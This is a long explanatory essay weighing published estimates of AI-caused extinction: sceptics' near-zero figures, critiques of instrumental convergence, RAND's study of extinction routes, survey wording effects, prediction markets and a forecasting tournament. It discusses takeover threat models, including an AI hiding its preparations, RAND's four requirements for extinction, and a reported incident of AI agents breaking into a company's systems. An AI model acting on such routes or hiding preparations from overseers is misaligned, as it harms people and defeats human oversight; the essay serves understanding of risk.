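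A reader can give Hinton's and Bengio's warnings some weight without adopting their numbers. If someone puts the risk at 5%, and thinks a leading AI scientist is twice as likely to warn of catastrophe in a world heading for one as in a world that isn't, one warning raises the estimate to about 10%. A second, if it is independent, raises it to about 17%, and a dismissal from LeCun, given the same weight, brings it back to about 10%. But the second warning should count for less, because Hinton and Bengio have worked closely with each other's ideas for decades and Hinton's usual figure already includes his colleagues' opinions.

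No one has a track record of forecasting human extinction, so the best available check on forecasters is how well they predict smaller events. Harford likes the AI forecasting project that Tetlock is involved in partly because it also covers losses of money and life that people would survive to measure. Hinton made one such forecast in November 2026, when he predicted an AI "Chernobyl" by the end of 2027, such as a temporary failure of the financial system or the power supply. If this happens, it will support his judgement about how dangerous AI systems are becoming, but it would be much weaker evidence about whether people can recover control of one.

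## Why do some experts put the probability near zero?

LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01% is one of several published figures close to zero. Andrew Ng, who helped start the AI research team Google Brain and the online teaching company Coursera, gave an even lower estimate to a US Senate forum in December 2023, according to *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026). A dash in the table means the figure is usually quoted without that detail.

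| Who and when | Figure | Event and deadline | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Ng, December 2023 | About 1 in 10 million | Human extinction from AI within a century | — |
| Grady Booch, software engineer, December 2023 | About 0% | — | As likely as all the oxygen in his room moving to one corner and suffocating him |
| Yann LeCun, April 2024 | Under 0.01% | — | Less likely than an asteroid wiping us out |
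| Marc Andreessen, venture capitalist, June 2024 | 0% | — | — |

These estimates are much further apart than they look. Ng's is a thousand times lower than LeCun's upper limit. LeCun's asteroid comparison also implies a lower probability than his percentage does, because an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, which is a one-in-a-million chance per century. Booch was probably joking with his oxygen comparison, because a room contains more than 10²⁶ oxygen molecules, and the chance that they all drift into even one half of it is a decimal point followed by more than 10²⁵ zeros. Superforecasters, who are also known for low estimates, gave Carlsmith's scenario a 1% probability.

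Other sceptics decline to give a number, and LeCun sometimes does too. According to Axios, he thinks any guess is a wild one, but considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". That claim is weaker than the one about the asteroid, since someone who sees a 10% chance of nuclear war could agree with it and still put the risk from AI at 1%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject all such numbers, high or low. People like them shouldn't be counted as saying zero, because someone can think the evidence is too poor for any estimate without being confident that AI is safe.

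A very low estimate requires great confidence in the reasons for it. Suppose the risk is zero if LeCun's reasons are sound and 1% if they aren't. To reach 0.01% overall, he has to be 99% sure of them, which is demanding but not absurd. On the same assumptions, Ng would have to be 99.999% sure of his reasons to reach one in 10 million. Very high estimates, such as the 99.99% chance of doom given by the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, also require great confidence.

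### Limits of present methods

In September 2026, LeCun told an audience in Paris that large language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next word, are not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026). He thinks an intelligent system needs an internal model of how the physical world behaves, and his company, AMI Labs, is trying to build one. In Seoul the following month, he said that today's AI only reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development (박, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, 2026).

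Those exceptions matter because AI researchers spend much of their time on mathematics and programming. A language model that is good at both might help them find the method LeCun thinks is missing.

LeCun doesn't claim that human-level AI is impossible. *Munk AI debate* reports that in a public debate in 2023 he thought it might arrive in 5 to 20 years, through research like his own. It also points out that if astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, nobody would deny that it was an existential threat. The limits of language models are therefore a good reason to give a lower figure than Hubinger's for the next decade, but they do little to support LeCun's own figure, which has no deadline. They lend more support to the position of Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher who debated on LeCun's side, because she expects his approach to fail as well.

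### Intelligence without a wish for power

LeCun told the BBC in 2023 that the fear of an AI takeover is "a projection of human nature on machines", according to Digital Trends' *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown*. On this view, people want to dominate each other because of how they evolved, and greater intelligence wouldn't give a machine the same desire. Andreessen made a similar argument that year in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, saying that AI is code that people build and own, not a living thing that evolution has prepared to fight for survival.

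According to the summary in *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, Carlsmith reasons, as Hinton does, that power helps with almost any goal, an idea philosophers call instrumental convergence. His argument therefore doesn't depend on AI wanting to dominate.

Thorstad, who gave the lowest estimate of Carlsmith's reviewers, disputes this step in his blog series *Exaggerating the Risks*. He distinguishes the claim that more power would help an agent get what it wants, which is almost trivially true, from the claim that the agent would try to disempower humanity. The second doesn't follow from the first, and a high estimate of the risk depends on it. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) raises five challenges to the leading attempts to prove mathematically that AI agents will probably seek power. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad argues that none of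 the leading defences of instrumental convergence establishes a version strong enough for the argument to work.

This is a good reason to distrust anyone who is nearly certain of a takeover, but it doesn't justify an estimate as low as Thorstad's 0.00002%. A claim that nobody has established can still have a 10% or 30% chance of being true. His total is so small mostly because he gave 0.1% to the premise that alignment is hard and 0.5% to the premise that humans lose power. Replacing these with Carlsmith's 40% for each, while keeping Thorstad's other four probabilities, raises the total to about 0.7%.

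Each side can cite the Hugging Face incident as evidence. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes LeCun as saying that OpenAI's agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". If so, they broke into another company's systems without any wish for power, as Carlsmith's argument would predict. But breaking into a company's systems is much less extreme than trying to disempower humanity. And whatever AI systems want, a person could still use an obedient one to seize power or kill people.

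### The comparison with aircraft

Ng expects engineers to make AI safe in the way they made flying safe. He said in New Delhi in October 2026 that nobody can control an aeroplane perfectly, but that engineers kept finding and fixing problems until they could control one pretty well. He thinks AI is in the middle of the same process, according to NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026). LeCun goes further and says that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jets.

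Axios uses aircraft to make the opposite point. It asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety saying that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing doesn't yet know how to prevent it. The failures also differ in scale. Investigators can learn from a plane crash because nearly everyone in the world survives it, which might not be true of an AI catastrophe.

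Suppose that the first serious AI failure has a 1% chance of being beyond recovery, and that engineers halve this chance after each failure. The total risk is then roughly

1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + … = 2%

Learning from mistakes keeps the total risk from growing without limit, but half of that risk comes from the first failure, before anyone has learned anything. For the total to be as low as Ng's one in 10 million, the first failure would need to have almost no chance of causing a catastrophe.

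If AI improves slowly, engineers will probably have enough time to learn from one failure before a worse one happens. LeCun expects gradual progress in different fields, with no all-powerful system suddenly appearing. He has called a very fast takeoff "utterly impossible", according to a comment on *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation*. The commenter also found even the fastest scenarios very unlikely but thought "impossible" was too strong. If AI systems begin to speed up AI research, engineers may have much less time between failures.

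LeCun's account of the 2026 incidents doesn't make the comparison with aviation more reassuring. He calls them "totally preventable" and blames badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test their systems. But aviation became safe because competent people fixed the faults, and he says many AI companies lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity.

### The difficulty of killing everyone

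The RAND Corporation, a US research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined the physical side of the question in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its team of three began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to prove it wrong. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, explains their conclusions in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

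RAND's 2025 report "On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence" found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive. Humans are too spread out for the explosions to kill everyone, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the farmland.

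Engineered diseases were harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. A combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. The team couldn't rule this out or tell whether it was likely.

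The third route was to heat the planet. Ordinary climate change wouldn't kill everyone, but a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases would leave nowhere habitable. That is less than the mass of plastic people produce every year. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the RAND report calls this "a true extinction threat", although the researchers weren't sure how AI would help bring it about. An attacker could also combine the routes, for example by using nuclear weapons on the survivors of a pandemic.

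According to the study, an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of killing everyone, control over key physical systems, the ability to deceive or persuade people, and a way to keep running after its human maintainers had died. The study doesn't rule out extinction. Vermeer says that it could not happen by accident in any of the study's scenarios, but that someone might plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without intending to. The team gave no probability and doubted that such forecasts are useful for policy.

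In reply, the Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that an attacker doesn't need to kill everyone to take control. It cites the 1940 bombing of Rotterdam, which killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and after which the country surrendered. It adds that an AI that had taken control could then exterminate people at any speed and by any method. One commenter defended RAND's choice of a narrow question and asked the critics for a concrete method the study had missed.

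The commenter has a point about scope, but the narrow question also limits what readers can conclude. This is the only one of the sceptics' reasons that applies to extinction but not to permanent disempowerment. Someone who finds it convincing could still share Shlegeris's 35% estimate for AI takeover.

The physical difficulties count most against predictions of early extinction. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, presumes that superintelligence will come eventually but rejects extinction by 2030. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he complains that he has never seen a sophisticated account of how a hostile superintelligence would kill everyone. RAND's work supports him on the date, because if enough people died today, the power stations and data centres that AI depends on would almost certainly shut down.

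### Reacting in time

Some sceptics expect people to step in before a danger becomes fatal. The developer known as 15, who created the speech generator 15.ai, puts extinction by 2100 below 1% because he expects that "humanity will always find ways to intervene". The commenter who discussed LeCun's remark about takeoff took him to be making a similar argument, that the risk today is very low, so developers should go ahead and reconsider if things look bleak later.

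There is some evidence for this. Ng notes that after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI and others began to take the security of AI agents much more seriously. But people can react only to a danger they notice, and an AI system capable of taking over might also be able to hide its preparations. The gradual loss of control that Duvenaud and Krueger describe might never include a disaster big enough to cause alarm.

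This reason also fits poorly with LeCun's opposition to slowing AI development, since a slowdown is one of the main ways people could react.

### Predictions that failed

In a 2023 newsletter, *Existential Risk?*, Ng endorsed the argument that every new technology sets off a moral panic. People once feared that lifts would cause brain fever and that recorded sound would harm babies. Ng added that Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking had warned of existential risk from AI about ten years earlier, though he acknowledged that the latest fears had more support from prominent scientists. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball says that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong.

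Musk, Gates and Hawking were worried about systems far more capable than any that existed at the time, so the decade since hasn't tested their warnings. Ball's point also applies to underestimates of AI, which insiders such as Hinton and Bengio made before ChatGPT.

A long run of false alarms is still evidence of low risk, but it can't support estimates this low. Under the formula Freitas Groff used, it would take about 5,000 harmless inventions to bring the estimated risk from the next one down to LeCun's 0.01%, and about five million to reach Ng's figure.

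### After the incidents of 2026

Neither LeCun nor Ng has become more worried. LeCun told Forlini that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity and has "zero concerns" about the recent incidents. In Seoul he called an AI takeover science fiction. Ng called the warnings "much more science fiction than science" in September. A month later, he described the Hugging Face attack as a set of "engineering problems to be solved". Constantin finds that Ng's wording has barely changed since 2023.

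Ng sees the September warnings as another campaign by companies that want publicity and favourable regulation, but Constantin's outlet found that people were imitating each other rather than coordinating. Some sceptics have commercial interests too, since Andreessen's firm invests in AI and LeCun's company is betting that its rivals have chosen the wrong technology.

Someone who starts with a very low estimate can reasonably raise it only slightly in response to new evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of catastrophe by how many times more likely the evidence would be if catastrophe were coming than if it weren't. If the 2026 incidents were ten times more likely in that case, Ng's estimate would rise from one in 10 million to one in a million, and he would still have no practical reason to worry. Raising it to 1% would require evidence about 100,000 times more likely if catastrophe were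 coming. Andreessen's 0%, taken literally, could never rise, because zero multiplied by any number is zero.

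## What do surveys of AI researchers find, and how much depends on the wording?

People like Yudkowsky, Hinton and LeCun attract journalists partly because their views are striking, so their estimates reveal little about what an ordinary AI researcher thinks. Katja Grace's research group, AI Impacts, has put the question to large numbers of researchers in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the latest round. The group collected the latest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, so they predate the Hugging Face incident by more than a year and a half.

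### How ESPAI works

For the 2023 round, the team wrote to about 20,000 people. It contacted every researcher who had published in the previous year at one of six leading venues (five conferences and a journal) and whose contact details it could find. A respondent could therefore be the head of a laboratory or a student with one paper on image recognition. Grace, Stewart and colleagues point out in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) that these researchers are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical factors that affect how AI turns out.

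Each respondent sees a random selection of questions, and most questions go to between 5% and 50% of respondents. This keeps the survey to about 15 minutes and lets the team put the same question to comparable groups in different words. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Some critics saw that only about a quarter of respondents had answered a particular question about extinction and wrongly assumed that the rest had skipped it. About 95% of the 2023 respondents answered one of three direct questions about extinction, and nearly all of them also answered an older question about the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome.

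For the latest round, the team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. The Hungarian business news site Portfolio reports that the team analysed 1,580 of these after removing replies from people invited by mistake.

### The direct questions about extinction

The general version asks how likely it is that "future AI advances" will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. A second version replaces the advances with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third is the general version with a deadline, "within the next 100 years". These were the answers in 2023:

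| Version | Share of respondents who saw it | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | About half | 5% | 16.2% |
| Inability to control AI | About a quarter | 10% | 19.4% |
| Within 100 years | About a quarter | 5% | 14.4% |

All three versions combine extinction with permanent disempowerment, so none of them shows how likely researchers think it is that everyone dies.

In the latest round, the general version had a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. All three versions together had 1,489 answers, with a mean of 18.2%. About 51% of the answers were 10% or higher, and 26% were 25% or higher. Hanania reported that a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less, so the middle half of the answers runs from about 1% to about 25%.

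The mean is nearly twice the median because of the people above this range. Suppose that the 49% who answered below 10% gave 3% on average, and that the next 25% gave 13%. To bring the overall mean to 18.2%, the remaining 26% must have averaged about 52%. The mean is then

0.49 × 3% + 0.25 × 13% + 0.26 × 52% ≈ 18%

and the most worried quarter accounts for about three quarters of it. "AI researchers put the risk at 18%" is therefore a misleading summary. Few of them probably gave a number near 18%, and the figure would fall below 10% if the most worried quarter answered 13% like the group below them.

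### A narrower event with a higher probability

Extinction caused by AI advances includes extinction because humans can't control AI, as well as extinction through misuse, such as someone deliberately using AI to design a pandemic. The general question should therefore have received higher estimates than the question about control, but in 2023 its median was half as high.

Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so no individual gave contradictory answers. If the same people had answered both versions in a row, most would probably have noticed the inconsistency and adjusted one of their answers. Using separate groups prevents this, so the comparison shows how the wording affects a person who hasn't seen the alternative.

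Chance differences between the randomly assigned groups are unlikely to explain the 3.2-point gap between their means. If individual answers have a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, a gap that large between groups this size would arise by chance in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. The 2022 survey, which had far fewer respondents, also had medians of 5% for the general version and 10% for the control version.

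A more likely explanation is that the control version names a specific cause, which makes extinction easier to picture, and people tend to judge what they can picture as more likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found the same effect in the early 1980s, when people gave a higher probability to a deadly flood in California caused by an earthquake than to a deadly flood anywhere in North America. A researcher asked about "AI advances" in general may think of better medical scans as well as systems that escape control. Some respondents may also have read the control version as conditional and estimated how likely extinction would be if humans did lose control, which could reasonably be higher than their answer to the general version.

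The medians exaggerate the effect of wording. Grace and colleagues report that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The 51.4% must be for the control version, the only one with a median of 10%. Because so many people answer either 5% or 10%, the median jumps from 5% to 10% once more than half answer 10% or higher. The means don't have this problem, and they differ by about a fifth.

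Limiting the question to 100 years also had a small effect, lowering the mean by 1.8 points and leaving the median unchanged. A commenter on *AI Impacts survey December 2023 edition* thought it logically possible but far-fetched that much of the risk lies more than a century away. The commenter also noted that answers about "disempowerment" and "extremely bad" outcomes need not match, because some people may think it would be good for humanity to lose power.

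Wording affected answers to the survey's questions about timing far more. In 2023 the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. A separate group, asked about every occupation instead of every task, gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues don't know why they are 69 years apart. One possible reason is that the second group first had to consider particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, which may have reminded them of difficulties. In the 2024 round the gap was still 56 years.

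This also matters for estimates of catastrophe, because most routes to catastrophe depend on very capable AI. A researcher thinking of the first question expects several decades of such AI before 2100, while one thinking of the second may expect none.

### Percentages, odds and round numbers

AI Impacts also considers whether people who say 5% mean something much smaller, such as 0.01%. Few people have practice with very small probabilities, and asking for a percentage may suggest an answer between 1 and 99.

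The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs tournaments and surveys on long-term risks, surveyed the American public to test how wording affects estimates. When it asked for a percentage, the median answer for human extinction by 2100, from any cause, was 5%. When it instead gave people examples of rare events and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X", the median was about 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of about 750,000.

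The lower answer, 1 in 15 million, isn't necessarily closer to what people believe. A dinosaur-killing asteroid strike alone has a chance of about one in a million per century, so the answer looks too low for all causes of extinction together, even if some people would survive the impact. The examples probably lowered the answers, much as asking for percentages raises them. Many people may have no settled belief about extinction for either format to measure.

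AI researchers work with probabilities, so the format should affect them less than it affects the public. If it does affect them, it would change the survey's median much more than its mean. In the breakdown above, the 49% of researchers who answered below 10% contribute only about 1.5 points to the mean, so if they all meant zero, it would fall from 18.2% to 16.7%. The mean depends mostly on people who gave answers like 30% or 50%, and they are unlikely to have meant one in a million.

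The median is also a poor measure of gradual changes in opinion, because many people answer in round numbers. In 2023 the 45th percentile and the median were both 5%, so a fair number of people must have chosen exactly 5%. When many answers are 5% or 10% and few fall in between, opinion can shift gradually without changing the median until it jumps from 5% to 10%. This may have happened between the last two rounds, when the median for the general version rose from 5% to 10% but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

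Ten per cent may also be a conventional way to say that a risk is serious and hard to measure. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the results of putting ESPAI's general question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The result was 10%, the same as the median researcher's answer. The models learned from text that people wrote, so this is better evidence of what people usually say than of the risk itself.

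Some surveys have respondents choose a range instead of writing a number. If the lowest range is 0–20% and the analyst counts everyone in it as 10%, a person who would have written 1% is recorded at ten times that estimate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a median of about 50% to a version of ESPAI's question. The use of ranges may be one reason the median was so high, though surely not the main one.

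Answering under one's own name could also change an estimate, but it's hard to predict in which direction. A professor might give a lower number for fear of looking like a crank, while someone at a safety organisation might give a higher one for fear of looking complacent. ESPAI's respondents face less of this pressure because AI Impacts doesn't publish their names with their answers. Comparing them with people who make public statements wouldn't show how large the effect is, because the two groups differ in many other ways. Hinton's private impression is higher than the figure he usually gives in public, but he attributed the gap to deference to his colleagues, not fear for his reputation.

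### Do worried people answer more often?

About 85% of the people AI Impacts wrote to in 2023 didn't take part in its survey. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a summary by Grace (2024), argued that researchers who aren't concerned about AI risk may not have opened the survey, and that they would have given lower estimates.

A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who respond differ from those who don't, but the bias can then be large. In the 2024 round, about a quarter of respondents put the risk at 1% or less. If the median among everyone invited was 1%, this group made up half of those invited, and everyone else must have been three times as likely to respond, at a rate of about 15% against 5%.

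A difference that large seems unlikely, because most invitees had little reason to expect questions about extinction. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid respondents $50 to attract people with no special interest in the subject. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction first appears on the third. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end.

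Some people recognise AI Impacts and know that it worries about AI risk. Grace thinks safety researchers are probably more likely to respond, and a few wrote to check that their colleagues had received an invitation. But only 10.3% of respondents said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had been "a particular interest" of theirs. Even if all of them gave the highest answers, removing them would leave the median at 5%, which is the answer now at about the 45th percentile.

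Others refuse to take part because they dislike the survey or its premises. A tiny informal poll suggested that they could make up 10% of non-respondents, or 8.5% of everyone invited, though Grace doubts that there are so many. If all of them would have answered zero and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the true median would again be at about the 45th percentile of the published answers, and the mean would fall from 16.2% to about 15%.

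AI Impacts also looked up people's backgrounds to compare respondents with non-respondents. Women were about two thirds as likely to respond as invitees overall, and those who did expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Because women make up about a tenth of the field, this has little effect on the results. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to respond, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their underrepresentation makes the published figures slightly too low. None of these differences in response rate is close to a factor of three, but people with the same background can have opposite opinions about AI.

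Grace's best evidence that worried volunteers didn't produce the 5% median comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the impact of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, and worry about extinction is unlikely to be why they joined the survey.

But this evidence also weakens the case for relying on the 5% median. If researchers who can barely remember thinking about the subject give the same median as everyone else, the figure doesn't depend on having studied it. It could be what a technically educated person says when asked about an unfamiliar danger that they can't rule out. The respondents' knowledge of machine learning still gives their answers some weight, but the 2,778 responses are quick guesses rather than independent investigations. Grace calls the answers rough estimates. She thinks they are most useful for disproving the claim that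 nobody who works in AI is worried, and for that purpose it doesn't matter much whether the true median is 5% or 2%.

AI Impacts' tests apply to people who were invited, and few people in some important groups were. The survey's authors think it under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the six venues, according to Portfolio. Sarma and colleagues note that surveys of AI researchers may also over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential, since such people are more likely to have chosen it as a career. Inviting more researchers would not correct this. Optimism about what AI will be able to do could either lower or raise a person's estimate of the risk.

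### Questions about concern and policy

Researchers look much less worried when a survey lets them name their own concerns. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes "our survey suggests not". Only 3% of the more than 4,000 researchers in the survey named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio. The response rate was 4%, well below ESPAI's.

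The two results are compatible even if both samples are representative. A researcher can see a 10% chance of an eventual catastrophe and still worry more about fake videos, which already exist. In ESPAI's own 2024 round, 83% of respondents thought the spread of false information by AI deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 46% for powerful AI with the wrong goals. The open question measures which danger comes to mind first, so the 3% result doesn't mean that the other 97% consider extinction unlikely.

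Newer polls ask questions in words that could stand for almost any probability. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. One respondent might call a 5% chance "very plausible" while another would require 60%. Someone could also find it very plausible that AI would pose a "major risk" and still not expect a catastrophe.

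Support for slowing AI development can't be converted into a probability either. Someone who thinks AI will cure many diseases might accept a 10% risk, while someone who thinks safety research needs another decade might want to slow down over a 2% risk. Nearly 40% of the Cybernews respondents wanted developers to slow down. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In ESPAI's 2024 round, 34% of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and another 34% said faster progress would. Their median estimate of the risk was 10%.

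## What do trained forecasters and prediction markets say?

ESPAI's respondents had nothing to gain by being right, and few had a record as forecasters. Superforecasters do have a record, and prediction market traders lose money when they are wrong. But both kinds of evidence depend on someone eventually checking the answer and paying the winners, which can't happen if humanity goes extinct.

### Why a market price can mislead

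In a prediction market, a "Yes" share pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the share costs 20 cents, people usually read this as a 20% probability, because anyone who thought the event more likely would expect to profit by buying.

Suppose traders are betting on human extinction within a year, and every trader thinks it is 20% likely. A Yes share pays only if everyone is dead, so it is worth nothing to them. A No share pays $1 in every future in which its owner is alive to spend it. Traders would therefore buy No at 80 cents, and even at 95, pushing the price of Yes towards zero although nobody had become more optimistic.

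A distant deadline can cause the opposite error. Suppose the question is about extinction by 2050, Yes costs 5 cents, and a trader is certain that humanity will survive. He can buy No for 95 cents and collect $1 in 24 years. At 4% interest, a savings account would turn the same 95 cents into about $2.43, so he leaves the market alone. Buying No beats the savings account only if it costs less than

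$1 / 1.04²⁴ ≈ $0.39

which means that Yes would have to cost more than 61 cents. At any lower price, even someone who puts the risk at zero has no reason to hold No until the deadline. Traders can also sell early, so the price depends partly on what they expect other traders to pay.

Two people can avoid part of the problem if one of them pays in advance. An optimist gives a pessimist $100 today, and the pessimist repays $200 in ten years if they are both still alive. At 4% interest, the $100 would have grown to $148, so the bet is fair at a 74% chance of survival (0.74 × $200 = $148), or a 26% risk. Without interest, it would be fair at a 50% risk. The optimist also has to trust that the pessimist, who expects the world to end, will save enough to repay.

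### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

Tournaments for forecasters have the same difficulty. They normally use a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people do best on average by reporting what they believe. One such rule, the Brier score, takes the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't) and squares it, and the lowest score wins. Someone who believes 20% and reports 20% expects a score of

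0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16

while reporting 10% would raise the expected score to 0.17. But the organisers can't calculate a score until they know the outcome. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, argue that ordinary tournaments suit the subject badly because this takes so long and because it is hard to find nearer events that stand in for distant ones. They want organisers to score forecasters on how well they predict each other's judgements as well.

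Their main method, reciprocal scoring, scores each team on how well it predicts another skilled team's median forecast, rather than on the outcome. The organisers can therefore pay the winners as soon as both teams have answered. The Astral Codex Ten post *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this might produce sincere forecasts. If each team expects the other to aim for accuracy, its best guess at the other's answer is the most accurate answer it can find.

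In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the method on questions whose answers later became known. They randomly assigned forecasters to different scoring methods. Those under reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those under a proper scoring rule, and both groups were more accurate than a control group.

The result may not hold for forecasts of extinction. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is 30% but expects the other team to say 5%, because everyone has read Carlsmith's report. She will score best by predicting 5%. If the other team reasons the same way, everyone will say 5% whatever they believe. On questions about next year's elections or prices, forecasters know from experience which methods work, so they can converge on the forecasts those methods produce rather than on a well-known number.

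### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and related subjects. They first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's arguments and could update their forecasts again.

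The organisers used reciprocal scoring for every question with a deadline after 2030. Participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Only these predictions counted towards the score, so participants had only an indirect incentive to take care over their own forecast. The organisers also gave prizes for well-argued explanations.

These were the median forecasts for AI. Catastrophe means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction includes the population falling below 5,000.

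| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

For extinction from any cause, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives medians of 1% for the superforecasters and 6% for the experts in all fields.

The AI experts thought extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Most of that gap comes from disagreement about whether a catastrophe will happen at all, which the AI experts thought nearly six times as likely. The two groups were much closer on how often a catastrophe would end in extinction. The ratios of their medians, which are only a rough guide to what individuals think, are about one in four for the AI experts and between one in five and one in six for the superforecasters. A common argument in the teams was that an AI would have little reason to hunt down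 people in remote places.

After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that by 2070 there is AGI, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour. The superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts, of whom only about 20 answered, raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The assumption narrowed the gap only from a factor of nine to a factor of six, so the groups disagreed about more than when AGI will arrive. Moving the deadline for extinction to 2200 narrowed the gap further, with medians of 3% and 7%, so much of the disagreement was apparently about how soon after AGI the danger would come.

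Participants with better reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates. The top fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088% for extinction by AI, less than a quarter of the figure for superforecasters as a whole. Nobody has shown that a good reciprocal score indicates good judgement about the distant future, so this pattern is not yet a reason to prefer the low numbers. The superforecasters outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with each other, so some may have already known what their friends would say.

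Well-known earlier estimates may also have influenced the experts. The reading material on AI risk listed seven, four of which were exactly 5%. One participant, who had put extinction by AI at 22%, suspected that others saw the 10% in Toby Ord's book and Carlsmith's similar figure as the extreme view and didn't want to go higher.

Nearly three months of discussion changed few minds, although the organisers rewarded arguments that improved other people's forecasts. One superforecaster wrote that the discussions mostly stopped being productive after a couple of weeks. The organisers asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15 of the tournament's 59 questions, which left little time for the ones most relevant to AI risk, such as how suddenly AI might go from human level to far beyond it. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Other participants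 complained of careless answers, including some that gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050.

The XPT doesn't show that a serious attempt at persuasion would fail. But a lack of time and effort wasn't the only obstacle to agreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute later had 22 people with opposing views work only on AI risk, the two sides still finished at 20% and 0.12%.

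Despite their low estimates, the superforecasters gave AI the largest share when asked how they would spend an extra $10,000 on reducing existential risks, as did the other group. Participants made their final updates by 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute has since checked some of their short-range answers, but most of the questions about catastrophe won't resolve for decades.

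### LEAP's ninth wave

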